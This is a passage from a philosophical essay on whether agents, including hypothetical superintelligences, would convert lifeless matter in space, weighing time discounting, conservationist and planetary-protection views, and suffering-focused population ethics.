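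PhilGoetz (2011), in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the LessWrong forum, made this into an argument against caring about space at all. The post imagines a civilisation that starts at the centre of the Milky Way, expands at the speed of light, and puts each star to full use on arrival. After t years it controls at most about 120t² stars. If value is proportional to the number of stars and its weight halves every ten years, the total value of the future is

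∫ 120t² × 2^(−t/10) dt, for t from 0 to infinity.

The number of stars grows as a power of t while the weight shrinks exponentially, so their product eventually approaches zero. PhilGoetz calculated that the first ten years contain about 97% of the total, but a commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, redid the integral and found that they contain only 3.3%. Even with this correction, the distant future contributes very little. About 3% of the value comes after the first century, 0.01% after the second, and two parts in 10²⁷ after the first thousand years.

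Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. He agreed that the present value of resources obtained in the far future approaches zero, but pointed out that the present value of the resources spent obtaining them does too. An agent that sends a probe 100 million years from now also discounts the resources used to send it over those 100 million years. The agent therefore has no reason to stop expanding at some later date, "modulo a constant factor".

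The two arguments answer different questions. PhilGoetz shows that an agent with a high discount rate wouldn't sacrifice much today for the sake of distant galaxies. Bostrom shows that the same agent, once it has resources far in the future, might still use some of them to get more. But his constant factor can be enormous. Suppose a probe costs c at launch and brings a benefit b after a journey of d years. At launch, the trip is worthwhile only if

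b/c > exp(rd).

This condition depends on the length of the journey but not, as Bostrom said, on the launch date. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 40 years to reach a star four light years away. If value halves every ten years, the benefit on arrival has to be 16 times the value given up to send the probe, which is easy for a machine that can take over a whole planetary system. For a galaxy 6 million light years away, even at nearly light speed, the ratio has to be about 10^180,000, and no galaxy contains enough matter for that. An agent with this discount rate might therefore spread from star to star through its own galaxy and stop at the edge.

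Discounting stops expansion between galaxies at the rates investors use, but not at rates close to zero. If a galaxy is worth 10³⁹ times as much as the probe, the crossing is worthwhile at any discount rate below about 0.0015% a year.

Probably few agents have such high rates of pure time preference. PhilGoetz took the rate from returns on investment, but Steve_Rayhawk pointed out in the comments that investors who care only about a purchase in the distant future would use the same market rates to compare gains at different dates, because money they have sooner can grow in the meantime. Investors' use of these rates therefore doesn't reveal how much they care about later events for their own sake. Yudkowsky's *Against discount rates* (2008) describes treating a family's need for clean water as 5% less important because it comes a year later as a form of discrimination.

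PhilGoetz used an exponential for consistency, since any other discount curve can make an agent reverse its preferences as time passes. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who pays a dollar to replace an earlier benefit with a later one, then pays another dollar to switch back when the dates are close. This is a good reason for an agent that discounts from the present moment to do so exponentially, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to discount in the first place, because an agent with no time preference is also consistent.

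People don't seem to discount exponentially. Carl Shulman remarked in the same discussion that they care more about themselves than about future generations, but not much more about people 100 generations away than about people 101 generations away. If an agent weights a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + rt), the number of stars grows faster than their weight falls, so most of the value again lies in the far future.

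Even exponential discounting doesn't limit an agent's ambitions if resources might also grow exponentially. If there is a tiny chance that new physics would allow growth at a rate g greater than the discount rate r, perhaps by creating new universes, that chance dominates the agent's plans, because the discounted value is proportional to exp((g − r)t), which increases without limit. One commenter on *Rationalists don't care about the future* took this as a sign that discounting was the wrong description of their own values. They said they didn't care whether happy people settled a distant galaxy in five years or in a billion, and that their concern for such people had an upper limit that the prospect of endless growth didn't raise.

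## Conservationist values as exceptions

Some people would rather leave a dead asteroid belt alone even if converting it took no effort and put nothing at risk. When Bostrom described his matter-organising superintelligence to the Extropians list in August 1997, Sandberg asked what it would do if it regarded "natural" or "unchanged" systems as good. He said this view was already common in human culture. He thought a superintelligence might also want simple forms of life and their surroundings to continue alongside its own structures, possibly for purely aesthetic reasons.

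Bostrom agreed the next day that such a mind was conceivable. Presumably it would value naturalness because its builders did and had programmed the value in. But he called these "specific values that would have to be explicitly added", so he saw no reason to expect superintelligences in general to have them.

### Where the values would come from

The same is true of any other final value. A machine that values happy minds or paperclips got that preference from its designers or its history. If the designers leave out both a love of wilderness and a love of happiness, the agent won't care what becomes of the belt. So Bostrom's reply doesn't help the direct argument, which requires the agent to value something that the rock could become.

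An agent that wants almost anything material already has a reason to use the asteroid belt's metal. For the agent to leave the metal where it is, someone has to give it a stronger reason to do so. This difference supports the instrumental argument.

Plenty of people might do so. The US Congress passed a Wilderness Act in 1964, and *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) finds that proposals to protect other planets cite it as a precedent, along with the Antarctic Treaty. Stoner (2022), in *The Ethics of Terraforming*, takes the popularity of national parks and wildlife refuges as a sign of broad agreement that people should preserve at least some wilderness. An agent that learned its values from what people write and do, and not from a designer's list, could pick this one up without anyone thinking to add it. (Parks are only indirect evidence, though. Most of them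 protect living things and places that people like to visit, so their popularity reveals little about attitudes to a rock that nobody has seen.)

Bostrom predicted that sentimental attachments, whether to Mother Earth or a lover's curl of hair, would fade once technology could supply the same feelings. Stoner gives an example that counts against this prediction. After hiking into the white gypsum dunes of New Mexico, Stoner thinks it would be wrong to make them green, and would think so even if another visit were impossible. Stoner wants the dunes themselves to stay white, so a machine that reproduced the feeling of the hike wouldn't satisfy that wish.

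Bostrom's 2012 list of things that help with most goals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, so an agent that wants the actual Earth to survive would resist swapping that wish for a pleasant sensation.

The trend in what people value doesn't clearly favour either side so far. Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, observes that people learned rather late to value places that offer them little comfort, such as Antarctica and the Sahara. Marshall (1993) argues that moral concern had already spread from the men of one's own community to women, foreigners and animals, and would naturally spread to plants, microbes and lifeless objects. Persson (2019), in *Ethics for an Uninhabited Planet*, calls this a slippery-slope fallacy, because each earlier extension had good reasons behind it and a further one would need good reasons of its own.

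### Four reasons to leave the belt alone

An agent that wants the asteroid belt left alone might hold any of four views, and they don't all conflict with the same part of the direct argument.

| The agent's view | What a utility function would have to measure | What the view denies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural states have final value | How close the matter is to its natural or existing arrangement | That the natural arrangement is unrelated to what the agent values |
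| Natural processes have final value | The whole history of the matter, including what caused each change | That any arrangement the agent builds could be better |
| Particular objects have historical or aesthetic value | Whether those objects survive | That a better arrangement is available, but only for those objects |
| There is a rule against interfering | Nothing, since the rule doesn't rank outcomes | That the agent may go ahead |

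In the example of the belt of ten cells, each either empty or full, an agent that values natural states might give the natural arrangement a score of 1 and subtract 0.1 for every cell that differs from it. The natural arrangement then scores higher than any of the other 1,023, no matter how many of them the agent's engineers can produce. The odds of one in 1,024 applied only because the agent's utilities were unrelated to the belt's natural arrangement.

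Suppose someone takes the asteroid belt apart and later puts every rock back exactly where it was. An agent that cares about the belt's natural state has lost nothing by the end, but an agent that cares about natural processes has lost something, because the belt is now there because someone rebuilt it. The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model can't represent the second agent's preferences because it assigns utility only to the final state. A utility function over whole histories can represent them.

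Rules are harder to represent with a utility function. Suppose a rival's probes will strip ten moons unless the agent strips one to build defences. If each stripped moon counts as −1, acting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −10, so the agent should act. Someone with a rule against stripping moons would refuse. We could imitate this refusal by subtracting a further 1,000 whenever the agent itself strips a moon, but the agent would still strip one if the rival threatened 2,000. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because no gamble with any chance of an infinitely bad result can be exactly as good as an ordinary outcome.

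An agent with such a rule can still fit the ranking claim, since it may think a garden would be better than the rock.

### Nature as a maker of valuable things

Rolston thinks the processes that formed planets and moons have something to do with value. He accepts that chance played a large part in where each planet ended up and how many moons it captured. But he thinks the variety was no accident, because nature regularly produces new and distinct things. He calls this "projective nature", from the Latin for throwing forward.

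Rolston says that a canyon or a planetary ring system has "formed integrity", meaning that it stands out from its surroundings and has its own structure and history, although it has no interests and cannot be hurt. For him, the value lies in nature's power to produce such things, so it existed before anyone could enjoy it. He compares lifeless worlds to the opening movements of a symphony, which prepare for the finale but are also worth hearing for themselves. He argues that we should not condemn Mars for failing to be Earth, just as we do not condemn a rock for failing to be a tree.

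He proposes six rules about what to respect: places that seem to deserve a proper name, exotic extremes, places with an eventful history, places where nature is still active, beautiful places, and places that change how people see the world. Jupiter's moon Callisto would qualify for its history, because its icy surface preserves the record of a bombardment four billion years ago. On our Moon, engineers might simulate a nuclear meltdown on the plain of Mare Imbrium, but not in the rayed crater Tycho.

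Schwartz (2012), in *On the Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*, argues that these rules don't forbid terraforming, the re-engineering of a planet to make it like Earth. People give proper names to almost anything, including the student section of a university sports arena. Mars may be unusual in the Solar System, but it is probably ordinary among the planets of billions of stars. If explorers discovered that a long-extinct alien race had terraformed Mars, they would surely find the planet's history more interesting, so it is unclear why human terraforming should make it less interesting.

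The point about names is fair, though Rolston had already excluded names given for convenience. The point about ordinary planets works for one project on one planet, but if a civilisation could convert every planet like Mars, the last one would no longer be ordinary. Adding to a planet's history can destroy evidence of its past. Stoner cites a warning that terraforming would flood the Martian lowlands and severely erode the highlands, where much of that evidence lies.

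Persson has a more basic objection, about what it means for a lifeless planet to have intrinsic value. If it means that people have duties to the planet, then the planet must have interests, but nobody can say whether a block of granite would be better off left where it stands or carved into a statue. If it means value that exists whether or not anyone cares, nobody can find out what has it. Persson borrows an example from a Monty Python joke, that for all we know, putting things on top of other things is what has objective value. He does find it very plausible that people on Earth value a lifeless Mars for its own sake. It is just as plausible that others would value bringing it to life.

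Persson's objection is a problem for Rolston's moral theory, but much less of a problem for the conservationist exception. The ranking claim is about what agents prefer, and someone can prefer that Olympus Mons, the giant Martian volcano, stay as it is without deciding whether its value is objective. The objection matters more if "plausible" values are only those likely to be correct.

### Places that change by themselves

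Asteroids collide, planetary rings disperse, and in about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant. An agent that values natural states therefore has to decide whether to let natural processes destroy them.

Suppose a conservationist agent wants as many asteroids as possible to be in their present condition a billion years from now. If it leaves a group of 100 alone, collisions will break up 40 and 60 will survive. If it turns five into machines that deflect the others from collisions, 95 will survive. The agent should build the machines, so it prefers a structured configuration to leaving the matter alone. Over long enough periods, this kind of conservationist is not an exception to the ranking claim, and it might end up running one of the largest engineering programmes in the universe to keep asteroids as they are.

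An agent that values natural processes would let the collisions happen. Rolston leans towards this view when he says that destruction regularly makes way for new creation, as when exploding stars scatter the material for planets. Baum and Owe (2022) doubt the case for preserving the whole cosmos, but they grant in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* that people could at least keep their own civilisation from altering it rapidly. But the agent needs a reason to count asteroids, and not its own buildings, as natural. Rolston describes human beings as an expression of nature's creativity, and says that this permits them to explore space and even exploit it.

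Phobos, a moon of Mars that Rolston uses as a test case, is slowly spiralling inwards, and tides will probably tear it apart within tens of millions of years. An agent that values Phobos in particular, or natural states in general, would want to push it back out. An agent that values natural processes would want to see the rings that the debris might form. An agent with a rule against interfering would do nothing.

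If nobody can prevent the destruction of Phobos, mining it shortly beforehand takes very little from an agent that values its natural state. The same is true of any natural object with a limited future, so valuing natural states may give an agent a reason to delay conversion but not to abstain from it forever.

Schwartz uses a case of this kind against Rolston, in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and wipe out humanity along with most other life. Rolston's fourth rule protects places of "active and potential creativity". The Earth is active, but an earlier impact cleared the way for mammals, and this one might clear the way for something else. The rule doesn't rank active creativity against potential creativity. Almost everyone would deflect the asteroid, but they would do it for the inhabitants. A lifeless planet has no inhabitants to consider, so a defender of natural creativity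 has to choose between what the planet is doing now and what it could become.

### Deserts and forests

Many people who would protect a desert on Earth have never asked whether they would protect one elsewhere. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote a trilogy about terraforming Mars, said he would consider it a travesty to irrigate Death Valley and plant forests there. Stoner uses such examples to argue that anyone who objects to greening even one hostile place on Earth already believes that greening land can be wrong. Parts of Mars are as extreme and beautiful as those deserts, and terraforming could not spare them because it would alter the entire planet at once.

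Schwartz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from environmental ethics, that people who revere life should, if anything, welcome a new place for it to grow. Most theories that find value in nature locate it in living things, which a sterile planet lacks.

The intuition about White Sands is strong, but it probably depends on White Sands being on Earth, where bare gypsum dunes are rare and green countryside is common. Everywhere else, as far as anyone knows, barren land is common and green land is rare. If rarity is a reason to protect a place, it is also a reason to want a second living planet. If a civilisation turned ten of the thousand barren worlds it could reach into forests, 990 would still be barren and there would be more variety than before. Stoner's examples support keeping many barren worlds, especially the most striking ones, but not keeping all of them.

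Stoner also argues against terraforming Mars on scientific grounds. If biologists found an island of living dinosaurs and killed them all for dissection, they would learn some anatomy but make almost every other question about dinosaurs impossible to answer. Terraforming Mars would likewise make questions about its climate and geology impossible to answer, including ones that nobody has thought to ask.

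This gives a civilisation a good reason to study Mars first, perhaps for a very long time. Marshall remarked that even after breaking open a million Martian rocks, nobody could be totally sure that the planet was lifeless. But the reason depends on how much is left to learn, so it would be weaker for the millionth planet of a familiar type. Persson points out that watching life and society develop on a new world would also produce knowledge.

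### What sort of person would do that?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, objects to terraforming without ranking outcomes. In *The ethics of terraforming* (1999), he applies a version of virtue ethics in which an act is wrong if it displays bad character. He calls changing whole planets to suit human ends "arrogant vandalism" and thinks it displays two vices.

One vice is insensitivity to beauty. In Nautilus' *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (2017), Sparrow compares the terraformer to a person who walks through the Grand Canyon unmoved. He says such a person would also struggle with other things that make a human life go well, such as music and love. The other vice is hubris. The scale of the project and the risk of catastrophe suggest excessive pride, and people who haven't learned to look after their own planet shouldn't remake another as a home.

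Schwartz replies that the charge of insensitivity works only if Mars is objectively beautiful. Sparrow turned to virtue ethics partly to avoid mysterious claims about intrinsic value, and objective beauty seems equally mysterious. On hubris, Schwartz notes that Sparrow worries about ending up with a poisonous atmosphere, but Mars's atmosphere is already poisonous to humans. Sparrow had also said that a species' proper place is one where it can live without too much of a struggle, which would put much of the Earth off limits.

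These replies don't refute the charge of hubris, since a failed attempt could still wreck the landscape. But the charge is weaker against a civilisation that has looked after its own planet for a million years and has practised on small moons. The Nautilus essay doesn't rule out exploring or colonising other worlds, as long as people keep their ambitions moderate and pay attention to what is there. So Sparrow's view mostly restricts how and when an agent may act. Only its appeal to the beauty of the landscape, which is a value in particular objects, supports an exception to the ranking claim.

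The philosopher Keekok Lee comes closer to a standing rule against interference. As Schwartz presents her argument, nature doesn't exist for human purposes and carries on without human help, while humans depend on nature, so they should regard it with awe and humility and keep a respectful distance. Lee includes Mars because its gravity affects the Earth's orbit. Schwartz answers that this is only a reason not to blow Mars up, since the Earth doesn't depend on the state of the Martian surface. He adds that awe doesn't generally require non-interference. The world economy is complex enough to inspire awe, but many people think governments have a duty to intervene in it. Both answers seem right, and the second would also apply to distant galaxies.

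### One asteroid among billions

*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* reviews proposals that whole planets and moons deserve care and should be left as untouched as possible, ideally free from any influence from Earth, whether by astronauts or robots. Few defenders of lifeless places would extend this protection to every loose rock.

Rolston finds a baseline value in every rock and cloud, since even the simplest things are products of nature's creativity. But he considers this value too slight and too widespread to act on, and thinks most meteoroids, lava flows and dust clouds call for no particular respect. Schwartz defends terraforming but also supports protecting some lifeless places. In *Where no planetary protection policy has gone before* (2018), he criticises a "life bias" in the ethics of planetary protection, which tends to recognise only reasons that involve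 extraterrestrial life. He argues that sites of interest to other sciences deserve protection too.

How much matter this kind of value protects depends on whether the agent treats similar objects as substitutes. Suppose an agent assigns a value of ln(1 + n) to having n natural asteroids of a common type, and gains a millionth of a unit of value from converting one. If there are a billion asteroids, losing one reduces that value by about a billionth of a unit, so the agent converts it. Each loss matters more as the asteroids become scarcer, and the agent stops when about a million are left, having converted 99.9% of them despite its real preference for natural asteroids.

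An agent that values every asteroid equally, however many remain, would convert all of them or none. If it valued each one at two-millionths, it would leave all one billion alone. Someone could hold that view, but it doesn't follow from caring about beauty, rarity or history, because most asteroids have little of these.

The best-known proposal to leave most of the Solar System alone doesn't rest on the value of asteroids either. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) suggest that humanity should use no more than an eighth of the system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. The other seven-eighths would be wilderness that people could visit and study but not stay in or treat as a resource.

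Their reason is that people are bad at judging exponential growth. At 3.5% a year, roughly the historical rate for iron, use doubles every 20 years. They estimate that a space economy growing at that rate would use one-eighth of the resources after about 400 years. Three more doublings would use up the rest in only 60 years, leaving little time to move to an economy that needs no new material. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times the resources of the asteroid belt, but would add only another 60 years or so.

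The limit is generous. Elvis and Milligan calculate that an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times the known reserves on Earth. Their figures put that eighth at about 1.5 million times the reserves for the whole belt, or 600,000 times without the four largest asteroids. They consider ordinary asteroids open to mining because concerns about integrity don't apply to them, and they would allow heavier use in one place in exchange for restraint in another.

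The proposal protects a great deal of matter, but mainly for future users. Elvis and Milligan say their principle could lapse if the economy stopped growing exponentially or people found a reliable way to stop that growth in time. The principle also excludes the Sun, which makes up more than 99% of the Solar System's mass. A patient agent with a steady population could accept all of their reasoning and still convert the matter the principle now protects.

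### Guarding nature takes matter

A conservationist who stays at home protects distant nature from their own interference, but not from anyone else's. If another civilisation might turn a galaxy into computers, an agent that wants the galaxy to remain natural has a reason to get there first.

Conservation also requires knowing what is there. Rolston warns that people cannot yet judge well which places deserve protection, and that choosing nature reserves in space now would be more foolish than asking Columbus to plan America's national parks. Elvis and Milligan want many more robotic missions for this reason. The Solar System has nearly 200 worlds large enough for gravity to have made them round. At the recent rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each one once would take 130 years. A ban on all influence from Earth would make such a survey impossible.

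Simple guards would need little material. Thousand-tonne outposts beside all 10²³ stars at the upper end of Ord's estimate would have a combined mass of 10²⁹ kilograms, about a twentieth of the Sun's.

A thousand-tonne outpost might be able to raise an alarm or move a small asteroid. It probably couldn't stop a rival that had already turned a planet into weapons, so the agent may have to convert more. Let f be the fraction of a system that it turns into defences, p the chance that someone else converts the whole system if nobody guards it, and q the chance if the agent does. If the agent wants as much natural matter as possible, guarding is worthwhile when

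(1 − f)(1 − q) > 1 − p.

If guards reduce the risk from 10% to 1%, the agent should be willing to convert up to 9% of the system into guards. If they reduce it from 50% to 10%, the limit rises to 44%, so a sincere conservationist could convert nearly half of the matter it wanted to protect.

Some conservationists would reject this bargain. An agent with a strict rule against altering anything beyond its own system couldn't use von Neumann probes, which copy themselves using local rock. It would have to build every outpost at home. Thousand-tonne outposts for all 10²³ stars would take more than 30 times the combined mass of the Sun's planets, so the agent would have to settle for much smaller guards or a much smaller territory. An agent that values natural processes could use local rock if it thought a small intrusion now would prevent a larger one later, but its guards would have to let collisions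 and other natural disasters happen.

### Exceptions to conversion and to acquisition

An agent that values natural processes is the clearest exception to the ranking claim. If any deliberate alteration makes a place worse, and nothing the agent could build there compensates for that, then leaving the matter alone is the best option. But the agent still has a reason to acquire the matter whenever someone else might alter it, and may convert a little of it for defence.

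An agent that values natural states is an exception only while those states persist without help. Once they need maintenance, the agent wants machinery to maintain them, and building it means converting some matter. Like other agents, it also has a reason to acquire resources, in its case to keep others from changing what it values.

Attachment to particular objects exempts those objects, and perhaps their surroundings, from conversion. An agent that loves Saturn's rings has a reason to control the space around Saturn, but that love gives it no reason to spare or seize an unknown galaxy. Persson discusses an undiscovered mountain taller than Olympus Mons. People can value it only through a general principle about tall and majestic mountains, and no such principle covers most rubble.

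Of these views, only a rule against interference can stop an agent from either converting matter or acquiring it. To do so, the rule must forbid taking control of a place as well as altering it.

The direct argument fails only for people whose dislike of altering lifeless matter outweighs everything they would like that matter to become. Such people may exist, and an agent could inherit their view. But someone can strongly want to protect White Sands or Saturn's rings, have no feelings about ordinary asteroids, and still prefer forests to most of the rubble in the universe.

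## Values on which added structure can be worse than none

Someone who has no attachment to rocks may still want the asteroid belt left alone. Converting it into habitats would put beings that can feel pain where there was only rock, and some of them might have terrible lives.

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The best-known examples are forms of negative utilitarianism. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Joseph Gottlieb, 2023) describes three. On the strong form, only suffering counts. On the weak form, happiness also counts, but less than suffering. On the lexical threshold form, both count, but some amount of suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

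The asymmetry is a related view about creating people. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the view that adding a person with a happy life is neutral, while adding a person with an unhappy life is bad. If a happy person never comes to exist, nobody has missed out. Suppose the belt could hold a million happy people and one miserable one. Under the asymmetry, the million add no value and the one makes the outcome worse, so the bare belt is better. If everyone were happy, the populated belt and the bare belt would be equally good.

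Simon Knutsson (2024), in an essay on the ethics of population size, defends the conclusion that no population is better than an empty one. He quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who wrote in 1998 that "nothing can be better than an empty world". Fehige held that a person whose every preference is satisfied is morally neutral, and that a single frustrated preference puts the person slightly below neutral. He compared this to a barrel filled to the rim, which can lose a glass of water but can't gain one. The comparison works if satisfying a preference only removes a lack. Anyone who thinks joy is good in itself, and not just as relief from wanting something, will deny that neutral is the upper limit.

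Unlike a conservationist, a strong negative utilitarian places no value on the rock. They would be just as content with a belt of slag, and would be glad to see a planet of starving animals become lifeless.

Strong negative utilitarianism is an exception to the ranking claim only because it ranks bare rock and a lifeless sculpture equally, since neither contains any suffering. The weak and lexical forms are not exceptions if someone could fill the belt with happy people and no miserable ones. People who hold these views would welcome that conversion, but they object to the ones that seem likely to happen.

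### A fixed share of misery

Suppose habitats in the belt would hold 5,000 happy people and 100 miserable ones. If each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −w, where w is the weight the agent gives to suffering, the value of converting the belt is 5,000 − 100w.

| Weight on a miserable life | Value of one converted belt | Value of a thousand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,900 | 4.9 million |
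| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −5,000 | −5 million |

The sign flips at 50, which is the ratio of happy lives to miserable ones. Using more matter never changes the sign, so an agent with a weight of 100 wants no belts of this kind. (The agent that counted goods and bads separately under a ceiling did want a few galaxies.)

David Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, compares the same two numbers, the weight someone gives to bad things and the ratio of good to bad that they expect. To estimate the weight, he asks people to imagine a utopia that also contains 100 people in extreme suffering, and to say how many people would have to live in it before it was worth creating. Someone who answers 10,000 has a weight of about 100. Althaus warns that the answer depends on the kind of suffering. The same person might demand many years of flourishing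 for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for an hour of flourishing.

Ordinary people may give suffering quite a high weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study that asked 172 people about creating a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, so they would reject the belt in the example. In their main experiments, Caviola and colleagues also found that people judged a population good overall only if it had more happy than unhappy lives. But the participants thought creating happy people was good, which conflicts with the asymmetry.

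Participants did not want as many happy people as possible, though. On average, they preferred a happy civilisation of one billion people to one of ten billion, and the median ideal size was 1.5 million. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that some participants may have worried about crowding, even though the question ruled out overpopulation and gave each civilisation several Earth-like planets.

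An agent with a weight of 100 might still accept a risky project. If the engineers could make all 5,100 inhabitants happy with probability p, and would otherwise produce the original mixture, the attempt is worthwhile when

5,100p − 5,000(1 − p) > 0,

or when p is above about 49.5%. On a lexical view, if some of the 100 would suffer beyond the threshold, nothing short of certainty is enough. Such a view breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, just as an infinite penalty does.

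In *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, Aaron, a contributor, defends a limit of this sort. He believes a perfectly rational and selfish being would not accept a week of the worst possible torture for any amount of happiness. The usual reply is that people accept tiny risks of terrible things for modest benefits. The standard example is a risk of death, and Aaron answers that death takes away something good and need not involve suffering. But people who hold lexical views still drive to parties, even though driving also carries a small risk of agonising burns.

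### How conversion could create suffering

Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011) describes several ways settling space could multiply suffering even if people stayed in control.

People might spread wild animals to other planets by terraforming those planets or sending out capsules that seed life. This adds suffering if the animals are sentient, and it makes the world worse overall if their lives are mostly bad. Tomasik thinks they are, because most animals die painful deaths soon after birth. He also expects digital minds to arrive within a few hundred years, well before anyone could finish terraforming a planet, so this scenario may matter less than those involving computers.

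A civilisation with vast computing power might also simulate evolution on thousands of kinds of planets, or simulate battles to plan a war. These simulations would contain suffering only if computer programs can feel, the simulations are detailed enough to include whatever produces feeling, and the civilisation is unwilling to leave that part out. The last condition seems least likely to hold for entertainment and most likely for science, where researchers may want to study those details.

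In Tomasik's third scenario, the possible sufferers are useful algorithms rather than simulated creatures. Those that learn from reward and punishment, for example, might resemble the brain's pain systems closely enough to suffer, and a civilisation could run enormous numbers of them because they do a job well. The scenario also assumes that painless methods are less efficient or that nobody looks for them.

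Finally, he expects surprises. For example, a discovery in physics might let people create far more minds or relieve far more suffering. He thinks they would be more likely to create minds, because people usually want to promote life.

Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70% that colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate excludes happiness, so someone who gives happiness equal weight could accept it and still favour colonisation. It also excludes any compromise that people worried about suffering might reach with the colonisers.

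His argument about energy supports the estimate even if the universe is already full of suffering animals. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's output, since by Bernal's figure the Earth receives only one two-billionth of the Sun's. A civilisation that used all of a star's output would add more suffering than it could remove by rescuing every animal on such a planet, unless it caused less than a two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the planet's animals do. This would be hard to achieve if most of the energy ran minds, but easy if it ran machines that feel nothing.

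### What future agents are likely to want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give the main argument on the other side. It has four premises:

1. Future agents will have the technology to shape the world as they prefer.
2. A considerable part of what they prefer will concern others and not just themselves.
3. Their preferences are much likelier to match the ones we would have after careful reflection, or to concern things we are neutral about, than to be the opposite of ours.
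4. Agents who set out to create good or bad lives produce far more value or disvalue per unit of resources than other projects produce as a side effect.

The third premise rests partly on the large number of possible preferences. An agent whose values drift at random is unlikely to end up wanting exactly what we think is bad. Even a paperclip maximiser doesn't particularly dislike happy people. Sadists exist, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most people would prefer others to be happy if it made no difference to themselves.

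Suppose future agents spend 1% of their resources on creating happy minds and a fortieth as much on creating miserable ones. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz use a guess of forty to one in a related calculation.) Each percent spent this way yields 1,000 units of happiness or suffering. The rest, about 99%, goes to unrelated projects, which accidentally cause one unit of suffering per percent. The total is 1,000 units of happiness and about 124 of suffering, so the future is good unless suffering counts more than about eight times as much as happiness.

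The result depends heavily on how much suffering arises by accident. If each percent spent on unrelated projects caused ten units of suffering, the total would be about 1,015 units and the future would be slightly bad even with equal weights. Factory farming shows that projects with other aims can cause suffering, since people want cheap meat and have no wish for animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the same example, and acknowledge that some of the most discussed risks of future suffering are side effects.

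Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that even a little concern for sentient machines would prevent most of their suffering, because designers could probably remove it and keep most of the productivity. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure because one injury can harm an animal more than any single meal can benefit it, and designers don't have to build that imbalance into a machine. This is a reason to doubt that artificial minds would suffer as animals do, but it doesn't show how they would feel by default, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz say is unclear.

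Suffering-focused writers also dispute what it means for future agents to share "our" preferences. Tomasik expects benevolent people who fill a galaxy with life to create a great deal of misery along with the joy. Under strong negative utilitarianism, the 1,000 units of happiness count for nothing, so only the 124 units of suffering matter. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that colonising an otherwise empty universe is bad on strongly suffering-focused views, and that their argument is less convincing for people with very unusual values.

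Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is only modest value in later generations being able to stop colonising space if it turns out to be bad. Agents wise and unselfish enough to stop would probably have colonised space fairly humanely anyway, and the agents who would do the most harm are the least likely to stop.

Their argument succeeds against the fear that future agents will want misery for its own sake. It is much less reassuring about agents who are indifferent to misery, since by the instrumental argument they have plenty of reason to use matter.

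### Objecting to minds but not to structure

A strong negative utilitarian has no objection to an asteroid belt full of telescopes if the telescopes can't feel. A small liking for knowledge or beauty would make the agent prefer them to bare rock. Knutsson favours a theory by the philosopher Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and allows other principles to settle ties. An agent who held that theory and liked sculpture would rank a lifeless statue above a lifeless boulder, and so would fit the ranking claim.

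Suffering-focused values are hard to apply because it is hard to know what can feel. Tomasik doubts that even a paperclip maximiser would leave a galaxy free of suffering, because its thinking machines might be sentient and it might experiment on sentient creatures. He also gives perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would count many ordinary physical processes as suffering. Bare rock would then count as containing suffering, and a suffering-focused agent would have a reason to rearrange it.

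Such an agent may also want to acquire matter to keep it from others, as a conservationist might. In Tomasik's example, humane people who colonise a region cause half as much suffering as aliens would. If aliens would otherwise take the region with probability P, colonising it first reduces expected suffering only when P is above 50%. But people might lose control to forces as uncaring as the aliens. If there is a 50% chance of that, P has to exceed 75%, and Tomasik found a probability that high hard to defend. The threshold would be far lower for an agent that sent only unfeeling guards and never settled the region. If the guards caused no suffering, any chance of worse colonisers would justify sending them.

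Colonisers might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains many things we would care about on reflection, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad. The expected share is therefore about 5% of altruistic resources. They also guess that altruists outspend malicious agents by forty to one, which puts malicious spending at 2.5% of altruistic spending. On these figures, colonisation prevents about twice as much suffering as it deliberately creates. The balance reverses if the ratio of altruistic to malicious spending falls below 20 to 1, and the calculation leaves out suffering that colonisers create by accident. Tomasik is sceptical of rescue missions because nobody has found any aliens, and environmentalists might want alien habitats left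 alone.

### What else the verdict depends on

Gottlieb compares everyone's welfare in a future with space colonies to everyone's welfare in a future without them. He uses Althaus's two ratios, but the comparison also depends on whose welfare counts. He argues that only conscious beings can be better or worse off, which excludes microbes and includes many animals. Some conscious beings might also count for more than others, so a benefit to people could outweigh some harm to simpler aliens.

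The comparison also depends on how the value of a population relates to its members' welfare. If total welfare matters, trillions of good lives in space are an enormous gain. On a person-affecting view, those lives add nothing, so the case for colonies rests on how they benefit other people. That benefit might be large, because a settlement around another star could survive a disaster on Earth. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people could therefore still want some matter converted into a refuge.

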